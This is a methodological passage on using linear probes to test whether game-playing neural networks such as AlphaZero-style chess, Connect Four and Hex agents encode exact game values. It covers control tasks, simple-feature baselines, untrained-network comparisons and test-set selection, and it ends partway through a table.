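For an AlphaZero-style chess network with twenty shared layers, the experiment could go as follows:

1. **Choose the positions.** The researcher collects 160,000 solved positions, for example, and divides them into 100,000 for fitting the probes, 30,000 for tuning and 30,000 for the final test. A position and its mirror image have the same exact value, so both belong in the same group. Otherwise the test would include near-copies of training positions.
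2. **Attach the exact values.** A program looks up each position in a tablebase. According to python-chess' *Syzygy endgame tablebase probing*, the documentation of a widely used programming library, the lookup returns a whole number from −2 for a loss to 2 for a win. Cursed wins (1) and blessed losses (−1) count as draws for a network trained under the fifty-move rule.
3. **Record the activations.** The researcher runs each position through the network once, without tree search, and saves the output of every layer. With 16,384 activations per layer, the 100,000 training positions produce 33 billion numbers, or about 131 gigabytes at four bytes each.
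4. **Fit one linear probe per layer.** Every probe uses the same positions, labels and fitting procedure, so differences in accuracy come from the activations. One more probe, fitted to the network's raw input, shows how much a weighted sum can do without any of the network's processing.
5. **Score the value head** on the same test positions.

The labels in step 2 describe the result for the side to move. This matters because AlphaZero's input always shows the board from that side, as McGrath and colleagues describe. If the mover has a queen against a bare king, the piece inputs look the same whichever colour the mover has. The label "win for the mover" also stays the same, but "win for White" would flip with the colour. A linear probe would then have to reverse its prediction for every position depending on one input, the mover's colour, which a weighted sum can't do.

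The network's inputs also have to match the label's assumptions, so the input for the fifty-move count should be zero. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* describes how Leela fills the history slots with copies of the current position when a position comes without a history, and the researcher can do the same.

Newer chess networks are often transformers, which keep a separate list of activations for each square. The Leela network in that study has 768 per square, or 49,152 per layer. A probe can use all of them or only their averages over the board. *Playing Dumb* (2026) used averages to study Maia-2, a network that predicts human players' moves at a chosen skill level. Averaging makes the probe much smaller and less likely to fit chance patterns, but it discards which square each activation came from, and that information may be essential in an ending where the result depends on one square.

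A labelled set already exists for Connect Four. Böck evaluated all 184,275 positions that can arise after eight plies and published the results as an opening book. The evaluation took 5 hours and 11 minutes on 16 processor cores. These positions all have eight discs and the first player to move, so a study would need Böck's full table to cover later stages of the game.

### What the comparison with the value head could show

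The value head outputs a number between −1 and +1, while the probe outputs one of three labels. Rounding the number to the nearest exact value would put the head at a disadvantage, because a win that the program often fails to convert would count as a draw. It is fairer to fit two cutoffs to the exact labels of the training positions, since the probe learns from those labels too. Outputs above the higher cutoff then count as wins, those below the lower one as losses, and the rest as draws.

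**The probe might predict the exact value more accurately than the head does.** The layer would then contain information about the exact value that is missing from the head's output. The head is trained to predict the own-play value, so this wouldn't necessarily be a fault in it. If a probe could separate difficult wins from draws with the same own-play value, that would be good evidence that the layer represents more than the program's expected score.

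But a less interesting possibility is that the probe used its 100,000 exact labels, which the head never received, to learn its own rules from simple features such as the number of pieces. It may also use parts of the activations that have little to do with the output. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) found something similar in models trained on sequences of chess moves. Probes for the current board agreed better with the true position than the models' own predictions did. But the directions in activation space that most affected the probe were almost at right angles to those that most affected the predicted move, so the probes and the predictions seemed to rely on separate information.

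If the probe matches the head, the result is hard to interpret without further tests. The probe may have found the exact value or just the estimate that the head is about to output, which is often on the correct side of the cutoffs.

**Accuracy might peak before the last layer.** In that case, the later layers have made the exact value harder to read, perhaps because they are preparing a different quantity for the output. Something similar happens with moves. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* applied Leela's policy head to the activations of earlier layers and found 8,648 puzzles in which the correct move was the top choice at some layer but not in the final output. In 63.4% of them, the correct move was still the top choice after the last attention step, so the final part of the last layer overrode it.

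The value head also tended to miss these wins, although its average win probability rose to 75.6% after the correct move. A middle layer could therefore favour the winning move in a position that the value head did not rate as a win. For positions with at most seven pieces, an exact-value probe could test whether the win itself was also readable at that layer.

A small peak could also be due to chance. With 30,000 test positions and 90% accuracy, the standard error is about 0.17 percentage points, so the best of twenty layers will look slightly better than it is. The researcher can avoid this bias by choosing the best layer on the tuning positions and reporting its accuracy on the test positions.

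If no layer predicts the exact value better than the raw input does, the experiment has found no sign that the network makes the value easier to read. The layers could still contain the value in a form that a weighted sum can't extract.

### A probe for the head's own output

A probe trained on exact values may have found only the value head's estimate. To check, a researcher can train a second probe on the same activations to predict the value head's output $v$. The second probe shows at which layer the network's estimate becomes readable. If both probes improve at the same layers and make the same errors, there is little reason to think that the network represents the exact value separately.

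The positions the head misclassifies are the most informative. Suppose the head, with its fitted cutoffs, classifies 9,000 of 10,000 test positions correctly. The table below compares three possible exact-value probes.

| Probe | Correct where the head is right (9,000) | Correct where the head is wrong (1,000) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the head | 9,000 | 0 | 90% |
| Same accuracy, different errors | 8,650 | 350 | 90% |
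| Higher accuracy | 8,850 | 350 | 92% |

The first two probes both match the head's accuracy, but only one copies its answers. Random noise couldn't explain the difference. A copy that randomly changed enough answers to lose 350 of the 9,000 the head gets right would change only about 39 of the 1,000 it gets wrong, and only some of those changes would be corrections. The other probe's 350 correct answers on those 1,000 positions must come from something else in the activations, although that could be a simple feature such as the piece count.

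The head probe is also a check on the method. The network computes $v$, so a linear probe should predict it well from the last shared layer. If it can't, the head's own nonlinear computation must be important, and an exact-value probe that fails at that layer is weak evidence that the information is absent.

A probe can accurately predict the output of a network's value head without showing how the network reaches its estimate. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied a network that solves puzzles by pushing boxes onto targets. They fitted a probe to the output of the network's value head, and it explained between 97.7% and 99.7% of the variance, probably by counting squares. This is plausible because each step lowers the score by 0.1 points, so the number of squares still to cross predicts much of the remaining score.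 The researchers had hoped to find separate values for competing plans but did not.

There is some direct evidence that Leela's value head follows the network's own play. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* averages the head's outputs after every legal move, weighted by the policy head's probabilities. For the 8,648 puzzles the network missed, the average was a 23.0% chance of winning, close to the head's direct estimate of 21.6%. The agreement was looser for solved puzzles, where the average was 70.4% and the direct estimate was 63.0%. A head that estimated the result of perfect play would give all these puzzles a high chance of winning.

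### Recent studies with other labels

Several recent studies come close to this experiment, but each lacks one part of it. Kong et al. and Boige et al. used exact Connect Four solvers to grade moves and outputs, but did not fit probes to the hidden layers. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes features in a chess network's late layers that mark high or low values, but checks them against the network's own predicted value, which is closer to a head probe than to an exact-value probe.

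*Playing Dumb* probed Maia-2 for 172 chess concepts, including king safety, tactical patterns and control of individual squares, but did not use exact value labels. It tested each concept after both of the network's transformer blocks and at 11 skill settings, using up to 5,000 positions with the concept and 5,000 without it. Probe accuracy stayed largely flat from the setting for players rated below 1100 to the one for players rated 2000 or more. Maia-2 therefore seems to carry about the same information about the board when it predicts the moves of weak players as when it predicts those of strong players. It would be a good network to test for exact values, because the moves it predicts for weak players can differ greatly from perfect play.

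Two studies of language models are less directly relevant. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) compares the internal features of models trained on tic-tac-toe with labels such as threats, symmetry and the winner. A program can compute the exact value of every tic-tac-toe position almost instantly, but the result under perfect play isn't one of the study's named categories. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) includes the mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium among its labels. This is a pair of randomised strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. Probes on the hidden states could recover the equilibrium, but a linear model given only the observable facts of the game could not, so the language model had apparently transformed those facts into a more useful form. The same comparison would work for exact values in a board game.

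### Nine patterns in 9×9 Hex

*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to the full experiment. It examines AlphaZero agents that Andy Jones had trained to play Hex on a 9×9 board. The main agent had eight layers of 512 neurons and searched 64 nodes per move. As Black, who moves first, it won 92.2% of its games against MoHex. Black always wins under perfect play, so the agent must have made at least one mistake in every game it lost.

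The study covers nine patterns that Hex players learn, which its authors call concepts:

- **Internal connections:** the bridge, crescent, trapezoid and span are virtual connections between stones.
- **Edge connections:** an edge template guarantees a link between a stone and one side of the board.
- **Ladders:** one player repeatedly threatens to reach an edge and the other has to block each time. A bottleneck favours the defender, while an escape lets the attacker break through.
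- **Useless cells:** these are dead and captured cells, which neither player should fill.

For each pattern, Lovering and colleagues generated 2,500 boards, about 2,000 for training the probes and 500 for testing them. They placed the pattern somewhere on an empty board and added random enemy stones. Boards without the pattern had the same numbers of stones, but with the pattern's stones scattered at random, so a probe couldn't succeed just by counting stones. They fitted a linear probe to the raw board and to each layer, repeated this at about 20 checkpoints during training, and used three random seeds.

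They also made two versions of each pattern. In the short-term version, stones connect the pattern to the player's edges, so using it is enough to win. In the long-term version, the pattern stands alone, and using it helps but doesn't yet decide the game.

### Control boards and selectivity

A probe might reach high accuracy because the pattern is easy to recognise from any list of 81 cells, with no help from the network. To allow for this, Lovering and colleagues made a control version of every board. They chose a random rearrangement of the cells and applied it consistently, so that a stone on c5, for example, always moved to a2. They ran the shuffled boards through the same network and fitted new probes to predict whether the original board had contained the pattern. Selectivity at layer $l$ is the difference in test accuracy:

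$$\text{selectivity}^{(l)} = \text{accuracy}^{(l)}_{\text{original}} - \text{accuracy}^{(l)}_{\text{shuffled}}$$

If a probe scores 95% on the original boards and 70% on the shuffled ones, its selectivity is 25 percentage points.

Shuffling the squares keeps all the information because it can be reversed. A linear probe on the raw board can compensate by rearranging its weights in the same way. If the shuffle moves c5 to a2, the weight for c5 moves to a2 too, and the sum stays the same. Selectivity on the raw board should therefore be close to zero. Positive selectivity at a later layer means the network's processing makes the pattern easier to find on real boards than on shuffled ones.

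A pattern can be present in the network even when selectivity is low. The ladder patterns had low selectivity because the probes could detect them easily even on shuffled boards. This ease may come from ladders occurring along the edges and having fewer possible arrangements. High selectivity is also ambiguous, because the network never trained on shuffled boards and may process all information about them poorly, including information unrelated to the pattern.

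Shuffled boards would be awkward controls for exact values in other games, because shuffling would leave discs floating above empty cells in Connect Four and could put pawns on the first row or the two kings side by side in chess. Random labels are the usual alternative. McGrath and colleagues used random numbers as control targets when they fitted probes to engine evaluation terms in chess. But if every position appears only once and has its own random label, even a powerful probe can't predict the labels of new positions, so the control score is at chance level.

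Hewitt and Liang, who introduced selectivity for language models in 2019, avoided this by giving each word a fixed random label, so that the same words and labels recurred in the test. A chess equivalent would assign a random label to each placement of the two kings. There are 3,612 legal placements, so each would appear about 28 times on average in 100,000 positions. With enough capacity, the probe could learn these labels, and its score would show how much of its accuracy on exact values might come from the same kind of memorisation.

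### Where and when the Hex patterns appear

By the end of training, the probes detected short-term patterns with high selectivity and long-term patterns with slightly lower selectivity. Dead and captured cells were harder to detect than most other patterns. Lovering and colleagues plot these scores but don't list the values. They use the layer with the highest test accuracy, which makes the scores slightly optimistic. With 500 test boards, an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points.

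Long-term patterns were clearest in the middle layers and short-term ones in the final layers. Lovering and colleagues found the same tendency in smaller agents with two and four layers. They suggest that short-term patterns may need information from the whole board and therefore more layers, or that they may be clearest near the output because they directly determine the next move. They see a similar order in the chess results of McGrath and colleagues, where being in check was clearest in later layers than the balance of material was.

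An exact-value probe may be most accurate at different layers for different positions. If a win is one or two moves away, the deciding pattern is short-term and the value may be clearest near the output. If the win is distant, the relevant information may be easier to read in the middle layers. A single accuracy curve for all positions could hide both peaks, so it is better to plot accuracy separately for different distances to the end of the game.

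The researchers also tested whether the agent could use each pattern. For the seven patterns that require a particular reply, they built 100 boards on which the agent wins if it plays the expected moves and loses otherwise. In the bridge test, White plays into one of the two empty cells of Black's bridge, and the agent has to answer in the other. The boards had to force the reply because the agent often wins more slowly than it could when it has a choice, which would look like a failure to recognise the pattern.

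The agent began to pass these tests about halfway through training, and by the end it could use all seven patterns. The full program with its tree search improved before the policy head did. Scores on the search-based tests also began to rise before the probes' scores, with the start of a rise defined as 5% over the starting level. The researchers conclude that the search finds a pattern first and the network learns it later by training on the search's choices.

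This order makes sense in forced positions. A wrong move there loses quickly, so even a small search can reach the end of the game without any pattern recognition. But the comparison depends on the threshold, because a 5% improvement may be easier to reach in a game-playing test than in probe accuracy. The tests also used different boards. The finding would be more reliable if the tests used the same positions and more closely spaced checkpoints.

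If exact values follow the same order, the program should start playing certain endings correctly before a probe can read their values from the network. To check this, a researcher could repeat the five steps at every checkpoint and compare the probe's accuracy with the share of the program's moves, chosen with and without search, that keep the exact value.

### Wasted moves

The test for dead and captured cells was whether the agent avoided filling them when it continued the game against itself. At the end of training, it still played at least one move that couldn't affect the result in about 25% of these tests.

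Most of these moves probably don't worsen the exact value. Lovering and colleagues point out that the training loss rewards winning but not winning quickly. In one position from self-play, Black had three bridges that together guaranteed a win, and the value estimates for all of Black's moves were above 0.99. In 49 of 100 games continued from there, the agent took more moves than necessary. Its value estimates were almost exactly right, so they gave the search hardly any basis for preferring the shortest win.

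### Patterns are not exact values

A bridge can appear in a won or lost position, and recognising it requires only the current board. The exact value depends on every connection on the board and on who moves next. The Hex study shows that a network can make strategically useful patterns easier to read, but it doesn't test whether the network combines them into the correct result. The researchers also didn't compare their probes with the value head, or alter the activations to see whether the agent's play changed.

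The short-term boards come closest to testing exact values. When an internal connection also reaches both edges, its owner has a guaranteed win, so the label "pattern present" also means "won". The result is unknown on boards without the pattern, because scattering the stones breaks the guaranteed connection but may leave the same player winning by another route. A probe could therefore separate the two groups perfectly and still be wrong about who wins on many boards without the pattern.

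A solver could supply the missing labels. The boards without the pattern may be slow to solve on 9×9, but a 7×7 version would be practical. Using positions from the agent's own games would also help, because the random enemy stones create boards that players would rarely reach.

Lin, Lake and Ma (2024), in *Limitations In Planning Ability In AlphaZero*, left a similar gap in a smaller game, a form of four-in-a-row in which players may place pieces anywhere on the grid. Their probes found three-in-a-row patterns in the network's middle layers and value head but did not find two-in-a-row patterns. They also wrote 92 puzzles in which the player to move can force a win within five moves. The program failed to find the win in 45% of them, although it was rated above the best human player in the comparison. Every puzzle has an exact value of +1, but the researchers tested only the program's moves.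 A probe could have tested whether the network's layers contained the win in the puzzles that the program failed, though fitting it would also have required drawn and lost positions for comparison.

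## How much of a probe's accuracy comes from simple features of the position?

Simple features can account for most of a probe's accuracy. A player with a queen against a rook usually wins, so a probe can score well on that ending just by detecting the queen, which almost any layer of any network represents. A probe can also score well because it learns the endgame from its training labels, because the network's architecture helps regardless of training, or because the test positions nearly repeat the training positions. In all these cases, the probe's accuracy can be high even if the network has learned nothing about the result.

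### Floor, ceiling and headroom

In October 2026, Garg proposed reading every probe score against two reference points. The floor is the best score possible from a declared set of simple features $O$, and the ceiling is the best score possible from the network's full input $I$. For a target $T$, they are

$$\rho_O^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid O)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}, \qquad \rho_I^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid I)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}$$

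Each fraction is the share of the target's variance that remains unexplained once $O$ or $I$ is known. The headroom is the gap $\rho_I^2 - \rho_O^2$. A probe on the hidden activations, scored by the share of the variance it explains on held-out data, has recovered

$$\frac{\text{probe's score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

of the headroom. A result of 0 means the probe does no better than the simple features, and 1 means it does as well as the input allows.

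These formulas use explained variance, which suits a numerical target. For categories such as win, draw and loss, Garg uses accuracy instead, as does the chess example below. Accuracy is a cruder measure, because a feature that raises the chance of a win from 60% to 90% explains more of the variance, but the best guess is still a win.

With exact labels, the ceiling on a probe's accuracy is 1, as long as the input contains everything the label depends on. If the labels accounted for the fifty-move count but the input omitted it, two positions with identical inputs could have different labels, and no probe could get both right. When the input is complete, the ceiling is the same for every layer and every network, trained or untrained, so scores need to be compared with the floor.

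Garg's Othello result shows how much can depend on the floor. It concerns Othello-GPT, a language model trained to continue lists of Othello moves (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, *Emergent World Representations*, 2022). The model is never given the board, and a probe has to predict whether each square is black, white or empty. This is harder than recording who played where, because a new disc flips any line of enemy discs it traps. Garg computed floors from three sets of features, each containing the previous one, none of which simulates the flips. The nonlinear probe's accuracy was 0.89 and the linear probe's was 0.74.

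| Simple features | Floor | Headroom recovered, nonlinear probe | Headroom recovered, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move number and location of the square | 0.62 | 72% | 33% |
| Also, whether one of the last four moves was on the square, and its distance from the latest move | 0.66 | 68% | 24% |
| Also, who played on the square and how long ago | 0.80 | 45% | −30% |

The third set describes the board as it would look if no disc ever flipped. The linear probe is less accurate than this baseline, so its accuracy is not evidence that the model tracks flips.

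Changing the labels reversed this result. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player to move or the opponent, instead of by colour. With those labels, Garg's linear probe reached 0.99 and recovered 92% of the headroom above a floor of 0.81. The model represented the effect of flips, but in a form that a linear probe for black and white couldn't read. A probe can therefore score below the floor even when the layer contains more than the simple features. One way to check is to fit a probe to the features and activations together and see whether it beats a probe fitted to the features alone.

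### Queen against rook, rook against rook

The endgame counts that Sadmine and colleagues published can be used to calculate a floor for a probe's accuracy on exact values in chess. They left out lost positions, where no move can be a mistake, so the only labels are wins and draws.

| Ending | Wins | Draws | Commoner result | Its share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen v rook | 890,800 | 49,184 | Win | 94.8% |
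| Rook v rook | 784,918 | 1,892,778 | Draw | 70.7% |
| Both together | 1,675,718 | 1,941,962 | Draw | 53.7% |

Suppose a researcher pools the two endings and a probe scores 90%. Always answering "draw" scores 53.7%, so the probe looks impressive. But a rule that looks only at the material, answering "win" if there is a queen and "draw" if there isn't, gets 2,783,578 of the 3,617,680 positions right, or 76.9%. The probe has recovered

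$$\frac{0.900 - 0.769}{1 - 0.769} \approx 0.57$$

of the headroom, compared with 78% if the floor were 53.7%.

The pooled score also doesn't show where the probe succeeds. The material rule makes 94% of its errors in rook against rook, so nearly all the room for improvement over it is in that ending. A probe could score 90% overall by calling every queen-against-rook position a win, which takes no understanding of that ending, and getting 88% of the rook-against-rook positions right.

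Researchers can fix this by balancing wins and draws within each set of material. Balancing them only in the pooled data hardly helps. If the researcher randomly discards draws until there are as many draws as wins overall, the material rule still scores 75.3%, because most positions with a queen are still wins. Balancing within queen against rook means keeping all 49,184 draws and randomly sampling an equal number of wins. Material then no longer predicts the result, so the floor for that feature is 50%.

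A control used in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) would achieve something similar without discarding any positions. The study examines language models' step-by-step reasoning, where a probe could score well just by detecting how far along the chain a state was. The researchers shuffled the real labels among states at the same point in the chain, so a control probe could learn only the success rate at each point. In chess, the researcher would shuffle the labels among positions with the same material. A probe trained on the shuffled labels should score about 76.9% in the pooled example, and any accuracy above that from a probe trained on the real labels comes from something other than material.

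Material is only the simplest feature, though. In rook against rook, a player who can take an undefended rook almost always wins, and a short program can check for that. The researcher could start by measuring the accuracy that material alone gives, then add captures and checks, then the distance between the kings. If these features together reached 85%, a probe at 90% would have closed only a third of the gap between 85% and 100%.

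Garg recommends choosing the features before looking at any probe scores, and reporting a series of floors when no single choice is obvious. An estimated floor can be too low, because a better classifier might reach higher accuracy with the same features. The floor classifier should therefore be at least as powerful as the probe.

### Simple features in Connect Four and Hex

In Connect Four, the number of discs determines whose turn it is and helps predict how likely a draw is, since draws are far more common on full boards. Immediate threats also decide many positions. If the player to move can complete a line of four, the position is a win. If they can't, and the opponent could complete a line in either of two columns, the position is a loss because the player can block only one of them. A program can find all such threats by trying each column once for each player.

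One data set removes some of these clues. *Connect-4* (Tromp, 1995) contains 67,557 positions with their exact values, all after eight plies, with no winner yet and no forced next move. Every position therefore has the same number of discs, and none is decided by a threat that the player has to block. The positions cover only one early stage of the game, and the researcher still has to calculate the accuracy of always guessing the most common result.

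Less obvious features may raise the baseline accuracy considerably. In *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games*, Garrido Merchán (2026) had a language model write the weights of game-playing networks without training them. With a limited set of tactical rules, the network needed separate entries for only 7.2 of every 1,000 positions on a reduced Connect Four board, compared with 47.3 on a reduced Othello board. These rules choose moves and don't predict results, but their coverage suggests that a few well-chosen features might predict Connect Four results fairly accurately too.

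In Hex, a natural feature is the shortest connection distance, which is the fewest stones a player would need to add to join their two sides if the opponent never replied. A standard shortest-path algorithm can compute it by counting each empty cell as 1 and each of the player's own stones as 0, and treating the opponent's stones as walls. If Black needs two more stones and White needs five, Black is probably winning. A floor classifier can use both distances and whose turn it is.

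This distance ignores bridges, the pairs of stones that the opponent can't separate. A second version could count the two stones of a bridge as already joined. A probe that beats the first floor but not the second may have found bridges and little else. As the features become more elaborate, they start to do the same calculations as a solver. Features that included every virtual connection would already give the exact value in many positions, leaving little for a probe to add. The researcher has to decide which calculations count as simple, and that decision determines what the experiment tests.

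### A probe that solves the endgame itself

A sufficiently expressive probe can learn the endgame from its labels, without help from the network. *Classification of the Chess Endgame problem* (2021) sorted endgame positions into 18 classes without using a game-playing network, and its accuracy depended on the classifier. Logistic regression, the same kind of classifier as a linear probe, was right 32% of the time. A neural network reached 62%, and a decision forest, which combines the votes of many branching sets of rules, reached 79%.

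At the extreme, a classifier can store the whole endgame. Garrido Merchán points out that a table with one entry per position is a simple kind of network, and reports one for each of two chess endgames. Testing on held-out positions detects a probe that only stores answers, because it has no entries for those positions, but not one that has learned general rules about the ending, because those rules also work on new positions.

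The usual remedy is to keep the probe simple. Hewitt and Liang, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), compared probes that label words by part of speech. Linear probes were about as accurate as small neural networks and had higher selectivity, which is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on a control task. The neural networks were more accurate on the harder task of predicting grammatical links between words.

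In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues object to this preference for simple probes. They question why a probe should be penalised for being able to memorise, and argue that a simple probe is more likely to miss what a network has learned. The linear probe trained on black-and-white Othello labels missed information that the network held, which supports their argument.

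The advice to use more complex probes does not help with exact values. Since the position determines the value, the best possible probe would score 100% even on the raw board, and accuracy can differ between layers only if the probe is limited. A researcher can usefully measure how much easier the network makes it for a probe of a given size to predict the value.

The practical solution is to fit probes of several sizes to both the trained network and a baseline with no learning, such as the raw board or an untrained network. Li and colleagues did this with two sizes. The table gives the lowest error rates at any layer of Othello-GPT for classifying squares as black, white or empty.

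| Probe | Untrained network | Network trained on random legal games |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 1.7% |

The nonlinear probe made nearly as many errors as the linear probe on the untrained network, but very few on the trained network. If it had been computing the board from the moves itself, it should have done well on both networks, as long as the untrained activations preserved the moves. The extra capacity helped only because training had produced a representation of the board in the activations.

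### Untrained networks as a baseline

In the same table, a linear probe on an untrained network does better than always guessing "empty", with an error rate of 26.7% of squares compared with 47%. The network's random weights transform the input but still preserve information about it. They also produce thousands of random combinations of the input, some of which may happen to help predict the label. In AlphaZero's chess network, each untrained layer would give a probe 16,384 such combinations.

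Probes for the current board usually do much better on trained networks than on untrained ones. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) reports how well linear probes find each type of piece, where a score of 1 means the probe finds every such piece and raises no false alarms. The scores were between 0.97 and 1.00 for the trained models and between 0.47 and 0.69 for untrained ones.

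In other fields, probes have sometimes done nearly as well on untrained networks as on trained ones. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (A S, Ranasinghe and Tam, 2025) probed a network that designs drug molecules. Linear probes read off properties such as molecular size almost perfectly, and control probes with random labels scored no better than chance, as they should. But probes on an untrained network with the same design scored within 0.036 of those on the trained one for every property. For drug-likeness, which the network had been trained to increase, the explained variance was 0.586 after training and 0.581 before. Only the trained network can design good molecules, so training had clearly changed it in ways these probes couldn't detect.

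Exact values may or may not be easy to recover from random combinations of the input, and the answer may differ between endings. Which pieces are on the board is easy to recover this way, much like the size of a molecule, but whether a pawn ending is won by one tempo probably isn't.

One untrained network isn't enough for a baseline, because its probe score depends on its random weights. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), a study of networks that analyse recordings of brain activity, found that two untrained versions of the same network differed in probe score by 0.030 on average and by up to 0.115. If a trained chess network beats a single untrained one by two percentage points, the gap may only reflect the untrained network's random weights.

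*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison into a statistical test. The researcher creates $B$ copies of the network with fresh random weights, fits the same probe to each, and calculates

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + (\text{number of untrained copies scoring at least as high as the trained network})}{B + 1}$$

If 3 of 100 untrained copies match the trained network's 90% probe accuracy, then $\hat{p} = 4/101$, or about 0.04. The smallest possible p-value with 20 copies is 1/21, or about 0.048, and with fewer than 19 copies it is always above the usual threshold of 0.05. Each copy requires only a pass over the positions and a new probe for each layer.

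The researchers applied this test to the language model BERT. When they probed for whether a film review was positive, every layer did far better than guessing, but no layer was distinguishable from 100 randomised copies. When they probed for parts of speech, only the middle layers passed the test.

A low $\hat{p}$ doesn't mean the effect is large, so a study should also report the gap in accuracy between the trained network and its untrained copies. If the untrained copies average 84% and the trained network scores 90%, training accounts for six of the 16 percentage points between the untrained average and perfect accuracy.

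### Mirror images and near neighbours

A probe's score on held-out positions is meaningful only if those positions are new to it. In a chess ending without pawns, rotating or reflecting the board gives up to eight versions of a position, all with the same exact value. With pawns there are two, since only the left-right mirror image is equivalent (assuming no castling). Connect Four and Hex also have two, but in Hex the second is a 180-degree rotation of the board.

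If a data set contains all eight symmetric versions of each position and the researcher puts a random 80% of the positions into the training set, the probability that a test position has at least one other version in the training set is $1 - 0.2^7$, or more than 99.99%. With two versions, the probability is 80%. How much this helps the probe depends on whether the network produces similar activations for symmetric versions of a position, which it may not.

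Colour-swapped copies are a more direct problem for AlphaZero-type networks. The input always shows the board from the side of the player to move, so a position and its colour-swapped copy produce almost identical inputs. They also have the same label, so a probe trained on one and tested on the other is tested on almost the same example it was trained on.

The remedy is to use a fixed rule to choose one version of each position, remove the duplicates, and then divide the data. Sadmine and colleagues reduced their endgame positions this way, treating colour swaps as well as mirror images as duplicates. Holding out whole games doesn't remove duplicates by itself because, as Li and colleagues note, different move orders can lead to the same board.

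Test positions that closely resemble training positions are harder to remove. Moving a king by one square often leaves the result unchanged, and consecutive positions in a game share nearly all their pieces. A probe could therefore label a test position correctly because it resembles a training position with the same result. For positions from games, the researcher can put all positions from a game in the same set, as Garg did for Othello. For positions from a tablebase, one option is to split them by the squares of the two kings, so that the test set contains only king placements absent from the training set.

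The simple-feature baseline needs the same train-test split as the probe, because test examples that closely resemble training examples can inflate its score too. A S and colleagues first split their molecules at random, then repeated the test with no molecular framework shared between the training and test sets. For drug-likeness, the probe's score barely changed, but the score of a baseline using simple chemical descriptors fell from 0.612 to 0.568. The probe went from 0.026 below the baseline to 0.019 above it. In chess, a baseline classifier could similarly memorise which king placements tend to win, and a random split would then overstate its accuracy on unfamiliar positions.

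## How does the choice of test positions change the result?

The same network can score well or badly against the same exact labels, depending on which positions the researcher tests. In queen against rook, Sadmine and colleagues found that Leela without search made mistakes in 0.8% of won positions and 4.6% of drawn ones. About 95% of the positions in that test are wins, so the overall error rate is 1.0%. With equal numbers of wins and draws it would be 2.7%. In general, if the test positions fall into groups, the overall error rate is

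$$E = \sum_g w_g\, e_g$$

where $e_g$ is the error rate in group $g$ and $w_g$ is that group's share of the test. The network determines $e_g$, but the researcher determines $w_g$.

Leaving positions out also changes the error rate. Haque and colleagues found that Leela's policy head made mistakes in 1.86% of positions with queen and rook against queen, counting only those in which some move worsens the exact value. The same mistakes occur in 1.27% of all 1,214,165 legal positions in their sample.

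### Tablebases, random play and the agent's own games

A tablebase gives every legal position the same weight, whether it comes up in thousands of games or none. This can overstate a network's ability, because many of the positions are trivial, such as those where a queen is undefended. It can also understate the network's ability in real games, because it includes positions that never occurred in the network's training.

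Random play produces only positions that legal moves can reach, but neither player defends against threats. In Connect Four, this often leaves one player with three in a row and the fourth cell open, and any network that has learned to complete a line will get the result right. Other random positions look nothing like those in competent games, and a network may misjudge them for that reason alone.

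Positions from the agent's own games show how accurate the network is where it normally plays. However, they resemble the training data, and some may appear in it. They also won't reveal an error if the agent never enters a certain type of position because the network wrongly evaluates it as lost.

A network's own games also repeat many positions. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) counted how often each position occurred in the training games of AlphaZero agents. In Connect Four and in Pentago, a five-in-a-row game with rotating board sections, the frequency of the $n$-th most common position was roughly proportional to $1/n^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0.8 and 1.0. If $\alpha$ is 1 and there are a million different positions, the 100 most common account for 36% of all visits. A test that counts every visit therefore depends heavily on a few openings.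 If the test counted each position once, those 100 would make up only 0.01% of it.

The choice of test positions changes the measured error because networks err more on some positions than on others. Neumann and Gros compared the value heads of Connect Four agents with a solver's labels and found that the squared error tended to rise as positions became rarer. This happened even though the solver needed far less time for the rare positions, because they tend to come later in the game. Counting every visit to a position would therefore give a lower average error than counting each position once, even with the same network and games.

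The temperature used to choose moves also changes the mix of positions. At temperatures below 0.05, the agents repeated a small set of popular games, which accounted for 75–90% of all visited positions. Yet the probability of choosing an optimal move in a given position stayed about the same up to a temperature of 0.5. The same agent could therefore show different average errors in games collected at different low temperatures, even though its play in any given position barely changed.

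Comparing several networks is safer when they are all tested on the same positions. Neumann and Gros pooled positions from the training runs of agents of different sizes, and larger agents had lower errors on this common set. They also tested each agent on positions from its own games, where a difference in error between two agents can come from the positions as well as the networks.

A researcher has to choose positions to fit a probe and positions to test it. A probe fitted to tablebase positions may rely on patterns that are common in the tablebase but rare in play. Also testing it on positions from the agent's own games would show whether its accuracy depends on such patterns.

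### Two test sets for Connect Four, one for Hex

Boige and colleagues built two Connect Four test sets of 1,500 positions each. The first, which they used for their main results, comes from games of random moves. The second comes from games in which a perfect solver played against itself but sometimes made a random move, which gives positions closer to those of serious play.

Random games tend to end quickly, so a plain sample from them would contain mostly early positions. To balance the sets, the researchers sorted positions by the number of moves already played and the number remaining, which serve as rough measures of phase and difficulty:

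| Subset | Moves played | Moves remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Easy opening | Up to 14 | Under 14 |
| Medium opening | Up to 14 | 14 to 28 |
| Hard opening | Up to 14 | 28 or more |
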